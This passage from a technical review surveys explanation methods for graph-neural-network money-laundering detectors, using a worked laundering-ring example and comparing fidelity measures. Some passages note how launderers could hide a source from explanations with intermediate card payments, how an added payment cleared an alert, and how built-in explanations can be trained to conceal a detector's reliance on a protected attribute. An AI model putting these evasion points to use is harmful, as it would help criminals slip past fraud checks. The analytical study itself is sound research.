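L_dist is the number of deleted edges. L_pred rewards moving away from the original prediction until the prediction changes. After that, only L_dist remains, which favours putting edges back. The method repeats this up to 500 times and returns the smallest deletion that changed the prediction.

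Lucic and colleagues tested the method on three artificial graphs with planted shapes. It deleted between 1.5 and 2.4 edges on average, even where a neighbourhood contained more than 1,100 edges. It found no counterfactual for 7% to 39% of the nodes, depending on the graph. A bank would need another way to explain alerts for which the method finds no counterfactual.

They also deleted the edges that GNNExplainer had selected. Even when GNNExplainer could select as many edges as the planted shape contained, the prediction stayed the same for 35% to 82% of nodes. This is expected because, as *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out, GNNExplainer is optimized to find edges that are sufficient for a prediction, whereas a counterfactual depends on edges that are necessary.

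The difference becomes clear if A uses six intermediaries instead of three. B's score is then almost 1. With a size weight of 0.1, GNNExplainer would keep the transfers through four of the intermediaries, because adding the other two would hardly raise the score. The smallest counterfactual would remove four of the six payments into B, and it doesn't matter which four. Both explanations are correct about the score, but they leave out part of the ring.

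The time for a counterfactual search grows with the square of the number of accounts in the neighbourhood, so going from 165 accounts to 4,150 multiplies the time by about 600.

*A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) notes that early counterfactual methods only deleted edges. Newer methods can also add them. *ATEX-CF* (2026) combines additions with deletions to explain predictions about nodes, using techniques from attacks on neural networks. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) keeps the same kind of loss but also allows changes to the nodes' data.

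Added edges are harder to use in an investigation because they represent payments that never happened. They can still reveal a weakness in the detector, as in the smurfing example, where adding a rent payment cleared B's alert.

### Deleting payments one at a time

Nguyen, Boersma and Acar (2025), in *Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks*, use a simpler method to explain their fraud detector, SAGE-FIN. They remove one edge, measure how much the detector's loss rises, put the edge back and move on to the next:

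C = loss without the edge − loss with the full graph

They then keep the edges with the largest values that form a connected piece around the account. For B, the loss is −log of the score, and the results are:

| Payment removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| M1 to B | 1.14 |
| M2 to B, or M3 to B | 1.04 |
| A to any one intermediary | 0.44 |
| M1's salary | 0.04 |

The top six are the six large transfers, in a sensible order, and the method needs only one run of the detector for each payment. But it works poorly when the evidence is redundant, so each payment appears to matter less as the ring grows. With six intermediaries instead of three, removing M2's payment to B would raise the loss by only about 0.01, because the other five would keep the score close to 1.

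Nguyen and colleagues call these explanations Granger-causal, after a statistical test of whether past values of one series help predict another. However, the calculation does not use the timing of the payments, so it shows what the detector depends on, not what caused the fraud. They applied it to Elliptic++, which adds 822,942 wallet addresses to the Bitcoin transactions in the Elliptic data set.

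### PGExplainer

Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, avoid the search for each alert by training a second network, PGExplainer, to produce the masks. For the payment from account i to account j, when the alert is on account v, it computes:

ω(i,j) = MLP ( zᵢ, zⱼ, zᵥ )

MLP is a small neural network, and the z terms are the detector's final states for the three accounts. For A's transfer to M3, the inputs are the states of A, M3 and B. A higher ω means the payment is more important.

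During training, the generator turns each ω into a random weight:

weight = σ ( (log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω) / τ )

Here ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and a small τ pushes the weight towards 0 or 1. The randomness makes the generator try many different subsets. The detector scores each masked graph, and the training loss compares this score with the original one. For B it is:

loss = −0.65 × log(masked score) − 0.35 × log(1 − masked score)

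This is smallest when the masked score is also 0.65. But GNNExplainer's loss keeps falling as the masked score rises, so it can favour a subset that makes the account look more suspicious than it originally did. PGExplainer adds size and entropy terms like those in GNNExplainer. Luo and colleagues also propose an optional term that encourages the explanation to include neighbouring edges together. This would suit money trails, but they did not use it in their main experiments.

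After training, one pass through the generator gives the weights for all seven of B's payments. The time to explain a new alert grows with the number of payments, whereas GNNExplainer's time grows with the number of payments times the number of optimisation rounds. Luo and colleagues measured a speedup of up to 108 times.

This speed comes with several limitations. PGExplainer covers only edges, so it would not show that A's account is new. The weight it gives a payment also depends only on the accounts at each end. If M1 had sent B 20 euros for lunch as well as the 8,800, both payments would get the same weight, unless the bank added the payment's own data to the inputs. The generator has learned from past alerts, so it may not pick out the right payments in a new kind of scheme. The bank would also have to retrain the generator whenever it retrained the detector, because retraining the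 detector changes the account states.

### SEFraud and the ICBC deployment

Some detectors produce a built-in explanation in the same pass as the score. *SEFraud* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes one such detector, developed by researchers at Huawei, Peking University and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC).

The detector first combines each node's data with its neighbours' data. One small network then turns the results into a mask on the node data, and another produces a mask on the edges. The masks reduce the weight of some data and edges, and a final network then scores the graph.

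To make the masks meaningful, training also runs the detector with the masks reversed. The triplet loss compares the two results with the truth:

L_tr = sum of max ( 0, d(y, p⁺) − d(y, p⁻) + α )

Here y is the true label, p⁺ is the prediction with the learned masks, p⁻ is the prediction with reversed masks, and d is the cross-entropy, which for a true fraudster is −log of the score. The margin α is 0.1. The full training loss is (1 − λ) times the ordinary classification loss plus λ times the triplet loss, with λ = 0.3.

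Suppose B is a known launderer and scores 0.65 with the learned masks. If the reversed masks give 0.09, the triplet loss is max(0, 0.43 − 2.41 + 0.1) = 0, because the masks clearly separate important payments from unimportant ones. If the reversed masks give 0.60, the loss is 0.43 − 0.51 + 0.1 = 0.02, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

The masks account for only part of the calculation. The networks that produce them use node states that already combine data from the full, unmasked graph, so a payment with a weight of 0 can still influence the score by changing the weights of other payments.

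The ICBC evidence comes from a different kind of graph than the one in the worked example. Its nodes are customers and their debts, and its edges are relations such as equity links and pledges, not payments. The benchmark data came from a simulator based on the bank's statistics. Most of the benefit came from explaining customer data, since removing the node mask lowered ROC-AUC from 99.69% to 96.97%, while removing the edge mask lowered it only to 99.37%.

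Li and colleagues then deployed the system on ICBC's real data. They trained it on one month and tested it on the next. Each month had about 86,000 nodes and 18,000 edges. ROC-AUC averaged 97% and recall was 0.98. The system took 0.4 milliseconds on average to score a node and explain the result.

With 18,000 edges, at most 36,000 nodes can have a link to another node. At least 50,000 of the 86,000 nodes (58%) therefore had no such links for an edge mask to highlight. By contrast, the AMLworld data set described earlier has about 17 payments per account.

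ICBC's experts also checked the explanations for 100 randomly chosen nodes that the detector had flagged as fraudsters. They found the explanations logical and consistent with their business knowledge. In one case the main reasons given were an equity link to a known fraudster, a low behavioural score and a large overdue balance. However, Li and colleagues report no comparison with explanations from another method or with deliberately wrong ones. A low credit score looks like a sensible reason for almost any fraud alert, whether or not the detector relied on it.

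### Why attention weights are a poor substitute

Some graph networks, such as the attention network that Shahbazi and colleagues built for AMLworld, compute a weight for each edge that determines how much a neighbour's message counts. These weights are a convenient candidate for explaining an alert because reading them takes almost no extra computation.

The weights for the payments into any one account add up to 1, which makes them hard to compare across accounts. Suppose the network spreads its attention evenly in the worked example:

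| Payment | Attention weight |
|---|---|
| A to M2, A to M3 | 1.00 |
| A to M1 | 0.50 |
| M1's salary | 0.50 |
| M1, M2 and M3 to B | 0.33 |

M2 has only one incoming payment, so that payment gets a weight of 1. The salary ranks above all three transfers into B, although removing it barely changes the score. A trained network would not divide attention evenly among an account's incoming payments, but their weights would still add up to 1.

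Ying and colleagues also point out that an edge has the same attention weight whichever account's prediction the analyst wants to explain, even though A's transfer to M1 may matter for B and not for M1. The weights differ between layers, so the analyst has to choose one layer's weights or average them. The weights also cover only edges, not account data.

Shahbazi and colleagues found that attention weights matched known laundering rings less closely than GNNExplainer did for most typologies, though not for gather-scatter.

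### How much speed a bank needs

Published times come from different graphs and hardware, so only times from the same test are comparable:

| Test | Method | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules with about 25 atoms | SubgraphX | 77.8 s |
| | GNNExplainer | 16.2 s |
| | PGExplainer | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training |
| Four sets of artificial graphs | GNNExplainer | 651–935 ms |
| | PGExplainer | 6–80 ms |
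| | SEFraud's masks | 0.5–10.6 ms |
| Industrial financial fraud system | GNNExplainer | about 7 s |
| | SEFraud's masks | 0.4 ms |
| Simulated euro payments | KONTOGRAPH, search | 575.6 ms |
| | KONTOGRAPH, trained explainer | 2.38 ms |

Yuan and colleagues ran the tests on molecules, and Li and colleagues ran those on the artificial graphs and the industrial system. GNNExplainer took 16 seconds on small molecules and less than a second on artificial graphs, a gap as large as many of the differences between methods. The ranking of methods by speed is therefore more reliable than the exact times. Trained explainers are consistently tens to thousands of times faster than a search.

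Whether this matters depends on when the bank needs the explanation. For a team that opens 200 alerts a day, GNNExplainer would need 23 minutes of computing at 7 seconds per explanation. SubgraphX would need a little over four hours at its speed on molecules, though real payment neighbourhoods would be larger and could take longer. Both methods could run overnight, before an investigator opens the case.

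The search must be fast when the explanation has to be ready with the decision. An instant euro transfer must finish within ten seconds, so a 7-second search would take most of that time. Even then, the system needs to explain only the alerts, which were 98 of the 2,000 payments in Abolfadl's timing test.

### A fast explainer that the test could not judge

KONTOGRAPH trains a "student" network to imitate a slower "teacher", Abolfadl's search method. The teacher repeatedly alters the neighbourhood and measures how the score changes. The student learns to predict the teacher's results in one pass, which took 2.38 milliseconds instead of 575.6, or 241 times faster.

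Abolfadl compared the two on 57 explanations. Their five most important payments had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.904, where 1 means identical sets and 0 means nothing in common. But the correlation between their rankings was −0.038, which suggests that the student learned nothing about which payments matter more, despite the high overlap.

Neither conclusion holds, because the median explanation had only one candidate payment. With one payment to choose from, both methods must choose it, so the overlap is 1 however bad the student is. The correlation is undefined for a ranking of one item, and the software recorded it as 0. Abolfadl therefore reports the experiment as a null result.

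A few more candidates would not fix the problem. With seven candidates, as in B's case, two methods that each picked five payments at random would have an average overlap of 0.57. An overlap score means little without the number of candidates. Abolfadl recommends publishing both and reporting results separately for small and large neighbourhoods.

There were few candidates because the highest-scoring payments in the simulation went mostly to new accounts with almost no earlier payments. A payment explainer adds little for such alerts. The investigator needs to know that the account is new and why the amount or timing is unusual, which a feature explanation can provide.

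### From selected payments to a written reason

An investigator still has to turn the selected payments into a reason for suspicion. Abolfadl's system uses counterfactuals to draft sentences for suspicious activity reports. Some counterfactuals remove specific payments, as in "removing these two payments would clear the alert". Others change only a feature, such as the total received in a day, and don't identify any payment.

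The first version used one template for both kinds. When the counterfactual changed only a feature, the draft read "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)", followed by an empty list. The corrected version uses separate wording for features and includes a warning that such an indicator "does not on its own identify conduct to report". The zero made the error easy to spot, but a smoother sentence with the same fault could have gone into a report to the authorities.

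Language models can write more natural text. *Exploring the In-Context Learning Capabilities of LLMs for Money Laundering Detection in Financial Graphs* (2025) uses a prompt that describes an account's neighbourhood in the graph and includes labelled examples of suspicious and ordinary activity. The model outputs a verdict and two or three sentences of reasoning. It also names the pattern, such as gather-scatter, which an edge mask cannot do.

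However, the language model assesses the payments itself and does not explain the graph network's score. For B, it might write that one account split its money among three intermediaries, which then passed it on to the same recipient. This description is accurate and would help an investigator.

The toy detector gives B the same score when the money comes from three unrelated new accounts, so the single source is not why it raised the alert. A mask that highlights the six transfers can also wrongly suggest that the detector recognised a scatter-gather. Removing or masking payments cannot correct this impression. The bank would have to replace A with three separate accounts and check whether the score changes.

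## Explaining models that remember past payments

Most of the methods in the previous section are meant for graphs without timestamps. A detector with node memory also responds to the order of payments, and its memory can carry the effect of payments it no longer uses directly, so an edge mask can miss both the effect of order and the effect of those earlier payments.

### What an edge mask leaves out

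Suppose the bank replaces the two-layer network with the simplified memory model from the worked example. After day 2, B's memory is 8.58. To score B, let the embedding step add the amounts of B's three recent incoming payments to this memory, and keep the earlier scoring rule:

score = σ(0.5 × (8.58 + 3 × 0.88) − 5) = σ(0.61) = 0.65

The total is again 11.22, so B's score is the same as before. (TGN's embedding step also uses the neighbours' memories, which the example leaves out.)

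Suppose A's three transfers arrive on day 3, after the intermediaries have paid B. The graph contains the same seven payments, and a network that ignores timestamps still gives B a score of 0.65. In the memory model, M2 and M3 have memories of 0 when they pay B, and M1's memory holds only the salary, so B's memory reaches 2.88 and its score is 0.10. The lower score makes sense because money that A sent on day 3 can't have funded payments on day 2.

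A mask can give A's transfers a high weight, but it can't show that they mattered because they came first. It also can't show that a transfer mattered because it came soon after another. TGN's messages include the time since the account's last update, so a trained model may score money forwarded within an hour higher than money held for a month.

Memory causes a bigger problem. The embedding step uses only the three payments into B, so a mask on that step has no entries for A's transfers. The table compares dropping a payment from the embedding step, which leaves B's memory at 8.58, with deleting it from the records and recomputing every memory from the start.

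| Payment removed | B's score, memory fixed | B's score, memory recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| M1 to B | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| M2 to B, or M3 to B | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| A to any one intermediary | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| M1's salary | 0.65 | 0.62 |

When memory is held fixed, removing any single transfer does not bring B's score below the threshold of 0.5, and A's transfers appear irrelevant. When memory is recomputed after each removal, the scores match the earlier counterfactual example, where removing any large transfer cleared the alert.

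Recomputing is accurate but takes a lot of computation. Deleting A's transfer to M3 changes M3's memory, then the memory of everyone M3 pays, and then of everyone they pay. If a bank processes a million payments a day, deleting a 30-day-old payment may mean replaying up to 30 million payments, and the bank would have to repeat this for each payment it tests.

### Searching past payments

Xia, Lai and colleagues presented T-GNNExplainer, the first explanation method built for temporal graph networks, in *Explaining Temporal Graph Models through an Explorer-Navigator Framework* (2023). Like SubgraphX, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, but it searches for a set of past events instead of a connected group of accounts. The search scores sets higher when they keep the model's output close to the original. A small pretrained network, the "navigator", estimates which events matter so that the search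 tries promising sets first. A replication, *[Re] Explaining Temporal Graph Models Through an Explorer-Navigator Framework* (2024), reproduced the main findings.

The number of possible sets doubles with each extra event, so the search needs a limit. Sussek and Heindorf (2026) tested the public code in *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*. That code searches over 20 randomly chosen events and keeps all the others. As with neighbour sampling, a random draw from a busy account will rarely include every payment in a ring.

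Later work applied counterfactual explanations to temporal models. *CoDy* (2024) searches for past events whose removal changes the prediction. *Training-free Counterfactual Explanation for Temporal Graph Model Inference* (2026) ranks past events by their structural influence and age, without training an extra network. Discounting old events, like sampling only the most recent neighbours, makes slow laundering harder to detect.

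### Recurring patterns in time

A search can select events that are scattered across the graph and across time. *TempME* (Chen and Ying, 2023) instead builds explanations from temporal motifs, short sequences of connected events. In its standard setting, a motif has at most three events among three accounts and runs backwards in time from the account under review. One motif for B starts with M3's payment to B and goes back to A's earlier payment to M3.

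TempME samples many motifs around the account. A small graph network turns each one into a vector, using the event data, the time elapsed and how often the same events recur in the sample. Another small network then gives each motif an importance between 0 and 1. Training minimises:

loss = prediction error + β × [ (1 − s) log ((1 − s) / (1 − p)) + s × sum of qᵢ log (s qᵢ / (p mᵢ)) ]

The prediction error measures how badly the selected motifs reproduce the detector's output. Here s is the average importance, and p is its target. The term qᵢ is the share of importance that goes to motifs of type i, and mᵢ is that type's share in a copy of the history with its events shuffled.

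The term in brackets penalises selecting motifs in proportions that differ from chance. Suppose s and p are both 0.3, and chains such as A to M3 to B make up 20% of the motifs in the shuffled history. If chains receive 20% of the importance, the term is 0. If they receive 80%, it is 0.25, so training favours chains only if they reduce the prediction error by more than 0.25 × β. A scatter-gather with three intermediaries has five accounts, too many for one motif, so TempME would have to select three chains with the same sender and final recipient.

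Chen and Ying tested their explainer, TempME, by measuring how often the model gave the same answer when it had only the selected events, averaged over selections of up to 30% of the events. On Wikipedia edits with TGN, TempME scored 95.8% and random selection scored 91.9%. With TGAT, a temporal model that has no memory, random selection scored 70.9%. Random selection scored higher with TGN than with TGAT on all six data sets, probably because TGN kept its memory, so its answer changed little whichever events remained.

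T-GNNExplainer and TempME hold the final memory fixed and vary only the events that the embedding step uses, so they would attribute none of the 8.58 stored for B to A's transfers.

### Tracing memory back to payments

MemExplainer, the method that Liu, Zhang and colleagues developed, avoids replaying the history by working backwards from the score. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the result of each calculation among its inputs in proportion to what each one added:

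Rᵢ = (hᵢ wᵢ / sum of all h w) × R

R is the relevance of the result, hᵢ is an input, and wᵢ is that input's weight. The shares add up to R, so the method can repeat the division layer by layer without changing the total relevance.

The example starts from B's logit, the input to the logistic function, which is 0.61. This is the sum of a constant, −5, and a term that depends on the account's history, 0.5 × 11.22 = 5.61. The example divides the 5.61.

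The division starts with the embedding step. B's memory receives 0.5 × 8.58 = 4.29, and each of the three payments into B receives 0.44. A method that holds memory fixed stops here, leaving 76% of the total assigned to a stored number that an investigator can't trace to specific payments.

MemExplainer then goes back through the memory updates. B's last update added M3's message of 2.78 to an older memory of 5.80, so the 4.29 splits into 2.90 for the older memory and 1.39 for the message. The message consisted of M3's memory, which receives 0.95, and the payment amount, which receives 0.44. M3's memory came from A's transfer, so its 0.95 splits into 0.45 for the transfer amount and 0.50 for A's memory, which came from the opening of A's account. The same steps divide the remaining 2.90 among the events behind the payments from M2 and M1.

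| Event | Through the embedding step | Through memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, M2 and M3 pay B | 1.32 | 1.32 | 2.64 |
| A's account opens | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| A pays M1, M2 and M3 | 0 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| M1's salary | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Total | 1.32 | 4.29 | 5.61 |

A's transfers and its new account now receive about half of the total. With memory fixed they received nothing.

In a real TGN, the memory update is typically a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which computes:

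new memory = (1 − g) × old memory + g × candidate

The gate g is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the message and the old memory. Liu, Zhang and colleagues give an example with two numbers per account. For the first number, the old memory is 0.1, the candidate is 0.075 and g is 0.537, so the old memory supplies 53% of the result and the candidate 47%. The candidate also mixes the message with the old memory. After the relevance is fully divided, 59% goes to the payee's earlier memory, 25% to the payer's memory and 16% to the payment data.

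The gate gets no relevance because it is assumed to control information without being information itself. This is a drawback for fraud alerts. If a small test payment matters only because it makes the gate keep an older, suspicious memory, the payment gets no relevance for that effect.

The last step selects a short list of events. Taking the largest contributions isn't always best, because a list made up only of events that raise the score can overshoot the original probability ŷ. MemExplainer therefore chooses the set of n events that minimises:

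−ŷ × C + log (1 + eᶜ)

C is the sum of the chosen events' contributions. The expression is smallest when C by itself would give the original probability.

### What the tracing costs

Each memory update leads back to two older memories, the payee's and the payer's, and each of those leads back to two more. Liu, Zhang and colleagues give the cost of tracing as proportional to:

2ᵀ × T × d²

T is the number of steps back, and d is the length of the memory vector. Each additional step slightly more than doubles the work, so going from 5 steps to 10 multiplies it by 64, and going from 10 to 20 multiplies it by about 2,000.

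Explanation times were moderate at the depths tested, at most 6 seconds with 10 steps. Tracing memory took most of that time for link predictions, while selecting the final events took most of it for predictions about nodes with many possible labels.

The main tests used five steps, but B needs six. The first three steps back from B's memory cover the transfers from M3, M2 and M1. The fourth step reaches M1's salary, followed by A's transfer to M1 and then, through M1, the opening of A's account. Stopping at five steps leaves 0.50 of the 5.61 unassigned to any event, so the contributions add up to the whole amount only if the trace reaches the start of the history. If M3 makes ten small card payments between receiving A's money and forwarding it, A's transfer to M3 is 12 steps back. Launderers can use such payments to hide the source from the explanation even when the detector still responds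 to it.

Deeper tracing doesn't always give better explanations. On two of the data sets, accuracy improved with depth at first and then got worse, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute to the larger number of events to choose from.

The tests of the method used nine data sets: Wikipedia edits, two sets of Reddit posts, company emails, a student forum, agricultural trade between countries, users' music genres and two collections of videos of human movement. None contains bank payments. The table shows the difference between the explanation's probability and the detector's when the explanation contained 2% of the events. A smaller difference is better.

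| Method | Wikipedia edits | Reddit posts (link prediction) |
|---|---|---|
| MemExplainer | 0.085 | 0.181 |
| MemExplainer without memory tracing | 0.106 | 0.293 |
| TempME | 0.122 | 0.279 |
| T-GNNExplainer | 0.131 | 0.354 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.144 | 0.321 |

Tracing memory clearly helped on the Reddit data and helped less on Wikipedia. It made almost no difference on the trade data, which are the closest to money flows. MemExplainer scored 0.153 there with tracing and 0.155 without, on a related measure of the gap between the two predictions. The trade graph has only 255 nodes and yearly records, so it's a poor guide to a bank's payments, where an account's last few hours can matter most.

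*Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) follows the same principle but measures relevance differently. Its method traces the effect of each event through all the variables it changes, and can also assign credit to combinations of events. That would suit laundering, where A's transfer to M3 matters because of M3's transfer to B. The tests used simulated epidemics, simulated social dynamics and a network of political events.

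### Connected subgraphs and Shapley values

*GRExplainer* (Li, Wang and Yan, 2025) generates an explanation instead of searching for one. It orders the accounts around the alert by time. One recurrent network then adds them one by one, and another predicts which earlier accounts each new one should connect to. The result tends to be a connected trail, which is easier for an investigator to follow than separate payments. GRExplainer trains these networks anew for each explanation, for up to 50 rounds.

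Its training loss combines a size penalty with a term for the difference between the detector's predictions on the explanation and on the full graph. Li, Wang and Yan say this term keeps the two predictions close, but the printed formula subtracts the difference, so minimizing the loss would push them apart.

They measured fidelity as the drop in the detector's output after removing the explanation, so higher is better. For TGN, the best values at any explanation size were:

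| Data | T-GNNExplainer | TempME | GRExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | −0.142 | 0.029 | 0.073 |
| Wikipedia edits | −0.122 | −0.003 | 0.226 |
| Online courses | 0.005 | 0.004 | 1.777 |

The 35,440% improvement that the paper reports for the last row is so large mainly because the best rival scored 0.005. Taking the best value at any explanation size also favours methods that do well only with long explanations. Over a range of sizes, GRExplainer did worse than TempME on the Reddit posts.

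Of these methods, only GRExplainer was tested on graphs described as financial, and those graphs contain no payments. They record how much users of two Bitcoin trading platforms trust one another, on a scale from −10 to 10. The detector was a snapshot model, and the tests covered 11 explanations on one platform and 47 on the other. GRExplainer's best fidelity scores on the two platforms were 0.620 and 0.890, compared with 0.624 and 0.875 for GNNExplainer, which ignores time.

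Shapley values were used earlier to divide a tree model's score among its features. Sussek and Heindorf use them to divide a model's score among the past events in the account's neighbourhood. Their method tests a sample of combinations of these events and fits a weighted linear model to the results.

Removing an event can cut the graph into pieces, so Sussek and Heindorf also tested replacing it with an "average event" between the same two accounts, with typical data and a typical time gap. M3's transfer to B, for example, would be compared with an ordinary payment from M3 to B. The value then measures how much the transfer's amount and timing mattered, but not how much the link between the two accounts mattered.

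A finer version divides each event's value among its data, its timing and the payer's role in passing on information from further away. The parts add up to the event's value. An investigator could then learn that M3's transfer raised the score because of its timing, not its size.

Only one of their tests used TGN, on data from online courses. When the unselected events were removed outright, the average gap between the original prediction and the prediction from the selected events was 0.049 for the finer version, 0.074 for the event version, 0.140 for TempME and 0.210 for T-GNNExplainer. GRExplainer's figures measure what happens when the selected events are removed rather than kept, so comparing them with these figures doesn't show which method is better.

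The finer version also exposed a fault in a common implementation of TGAT. When an account had too few neighbours, the software filled the empty slots with dummy events at time 0, so the time since a dummy event revealed the current date. A fraud detector with this fault could learn that new accounts were riskier in a particular month of the training data, instead of learning what made them risky.

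GRExplainer and the Shapley methods choose from the events in the neighbourhood that the detector uses to compute the score. With a one-layer TGN, A's transfers to the intermediaries are outside that neighbourhood, so these methods could not list them.

| Method | Credits events held only in memory | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| T-GNNExplainer | No | 27 s and 110 s in two tests on Wikipedia edits |
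| TempME | No | 0.13 s and 1.1 s in the same two tests, after training |
| Shapley values for events | No | 1.8 s on Wikipedia edits |
| Shapley values for event features | No | 50 s per event on Wikipedia edits |
| GRExplainer | No | About 22 s on Wikipedia edits with TGN |
| MemExplainer | Yes | Up to 6 s with 10 steps back |

The figure for GRExplainer assumes that the published total covers all 100 explanations in the test. Sussek and Heindorf found that TempME needs several hours of preparation, so GRExplainer can appear much faster in comparisons that include that time. For 200 alerts a day, MemExplainer would need at most 20 minutes at the speed in the table. Explaining the features of three events per alert would take more than eight hours.

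### Temporal models with built-in explanations

Some temporal models have built-in explanations, as SEFraud does. *Self-Explainable Temporal Graph Networks based on Graph Information Bottleneck* (2024) presents one, called TGIB. During scoring, it limits how much information each candidate past event can contribute to the prediction. Training rewards accurate predictions that use little information, so unimportant events contribute less, and the events that still contribute form the explanation. TempME uses a similar trade-off but applies it to an existing detector.

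A bank that used TGIB would not need a separate explainer, and its developers report that the model can keep learning as the graph grows, without retraining from scratch. But the bank would have to replace its current detector with TGIB, which would have to catch as much crime as the old one.

A built-in explanation can miss the source of the money if the model also keeps node memory. Suppose the model limits the information it uses from M3's payment to B, and its representation of that payment already includes M3's memory, which carries A's influence. The model then keeps or drops A's influence together with M3's payment. The explanation would list M3's payment, and the investigator would still need a method such as MemExplainer to find A.

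## Whether the explanations are correct

A supervisor who audits a detector needs to know whether the payments in an explanation drove the score, while an investigator needs to know whether those payments were part of a crime. If a bank asks experienced staff for their opinion of the explanations, it learns only whether the explanations look right to an expert.

An explanation can be correct in one sense and wrong in another. Suppose a badly trained detector had raised the alert on B mainly because of M1's salary. An explanation that highlighted the salary would describe the detector correctly, but it would miss the ring and an expert would reject it. An explanation that highlighted the six large transfers would match the ring and satisfy the expert, but it would hide the fault in the detector. Researchers use "fidelity" or "faithfulness" for agreement with the detector, "ground-truth overlap"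 for agreement with the known ring, and "plausibility" for agreement with human expectations.

In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) prove a result about detectors that almost never err. Under certain conditions, a small explanation that contains nearly all the information behind such a detector's output also contains nearly all the information about the true label. This offers little assurance when crime is rare, because a detector that flags nothing is wrong about only 0.1% of AMLworld payments, and an empty explanation accounts for its output perfectly.

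### Fidelity scores

The usual fidelity measures remove payments and record how the score changes:

Fid₊ = score on the full graph − score without the explanation

Fid₋ = score on the full graph − score on the explanation alone

Fid_Δ = Fid₊ − Fid₋

A high Fid₊ means that the score needs the highlighted payments. A low Fid₋ means that these payments are enough to produce it. The characterization score combines the two as the harmonic mean of Fid₊ and 1 − Fid₋. For B, whose full score is 0.65, the measures are:

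| Explanation | Fid₊ | Fid₋ | Fid_Δ | Characterization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven payments | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| The six large transfers | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| The three transfers into B | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| M1's transfer to B | 0.44 | 0.63 | −0.19 | 0.40 |

Fid₊ does not distinguish between the first three explanations, because removing B's incoming payments also cuts off everything upstream of them. Fid₋ shows that the three transfers into B are not enough without A's.

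An explanation that includes every edge in the graph scores best but explains nothing. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) therefore compares only explanations with the same sparsity, which is the share of edges outside the explanation.

Some researchers use a version of Fid₊, given in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), that counts only whether the predicted label changes. Removing M1's transfer takes B below the threshold of 0.5, so on this measure the single transfer scores as high as the whole ring. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that an explanation can score well on one faithfulness measure and badly on another.

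### Graphs the detector never saw

Removing payments creates a graph unlike any in the training data, and a model's output on such a graph may mean little. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a molecule data set in which the part that makes a molecule harmful has only two edges. When the rest of the molecule is removed, a network trained on whole molecules has to classify a two-edge fragment.

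The same thing can happen with payments. If a test keeps only three of an account's 17 payments, the account looks almost new, and a detector that tends to score new accounts as suspicious may give it a high score for that reason alone. Fid₋ would then look excellent no matter which three payments the explainer chose.

Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- *GInX-Eval* (2023) retrains the model on the altered graphs, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. But this tests a new model. It can show that the removed payments contained useful information, not that the bank's detector used them.
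- Zheng and colleagues leave the detector alone and delete only a random part of the edges at a time. Removing one of the six large transfers at random lowers B's score by 0.33 on average, and the other payments stay in place. On artificial and real data, their measures agreed better with known correct explanations than the standard ones did.
- F-Fidelity, a later method from the same group, fine-tunes the model for the test, which again means measuring a slightly different model.

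### Two ways to delete a payment

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two ways to "delete" an edge. Structural deletion takes the payment out of the graph, and the network recalculates every average and attention weight that depended on it. Message suppression sets the payment's message to zero but still counts the payment.

Structural deletion and message suppression give the same result in the toy network because it adds up its messages. If the second layer averaged them instead, B would receive 3.02 from M1 and 2.78 from each of M2 and M3, an average of 2.86. Structural deletion of M1's transfer would leave an average of 2.78, so the transfer would seem almost irrelevant. Message suppression would still divide the sum of the two remaining messages by three, giving 1.85, so the transfer would seem important.

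Di Mauro and colleagues ranked the edges of each test graph twice, once with each kind of deletion, and measured the fidelity of both rankings in both ways. For networks that add up messages, the choice made no difference, as their theory predicts. For networks that average messages or use attention, each ranking did better under the kind of deletion that had produced it in nine of the 11 combinations of data set and network they tested. Someone comparing two explainers can therefore decide which one wins, perhaps without noticing, by choosing how to delete edges.

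Their tests used molecules, online discussions and artificial graphs, not payments. The problem also applies to fraud detectors, because Shahbazi and colleagues built their detector on GATv2, the attention network they tested. Neither kind of deletion is always right. An investigator who asks what the score would have been if a payment had never happened needs structural deletion. The version of GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric, a common software library, suppresses messages instead.

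*Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* notes that the published fidelity of SubgraphX has a related problem, because blanked-out nodes can still pass on messages from other nodes.

### Built-in explanations that hide the reason

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that a built-in explanation can be useless even though the model computes its score from the part of the graph that it highlights.

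In these models, an extractor reads the whole graph and selects part of it, and a classifier makes the prediction from that part. Suppose every account pays a monthly fee and receives monthly interest. The extractor could learn to select the fee for launderers and the interest for everyone else, and the classifier would only need to learn that a selected fee means laundering. The predictions could be perfect, yet every explanation would be a payment that all accounts have. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published designs can reach the best possible accuracy in this way.

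They then deliberately trained three designs on four data sets to highlight irrelevant items, such as the punctuation in a sentence. In 11 of the 12 cases, the explanations matched the planted ones with an F1 above 92 out of 100. Accuracy never fell by more than two points and sometimes rose. A developer could use this trick to hide a detector's reliance on a protected attribute, but Azzolin and colleagues found that such explanations can also arise without manipulation.

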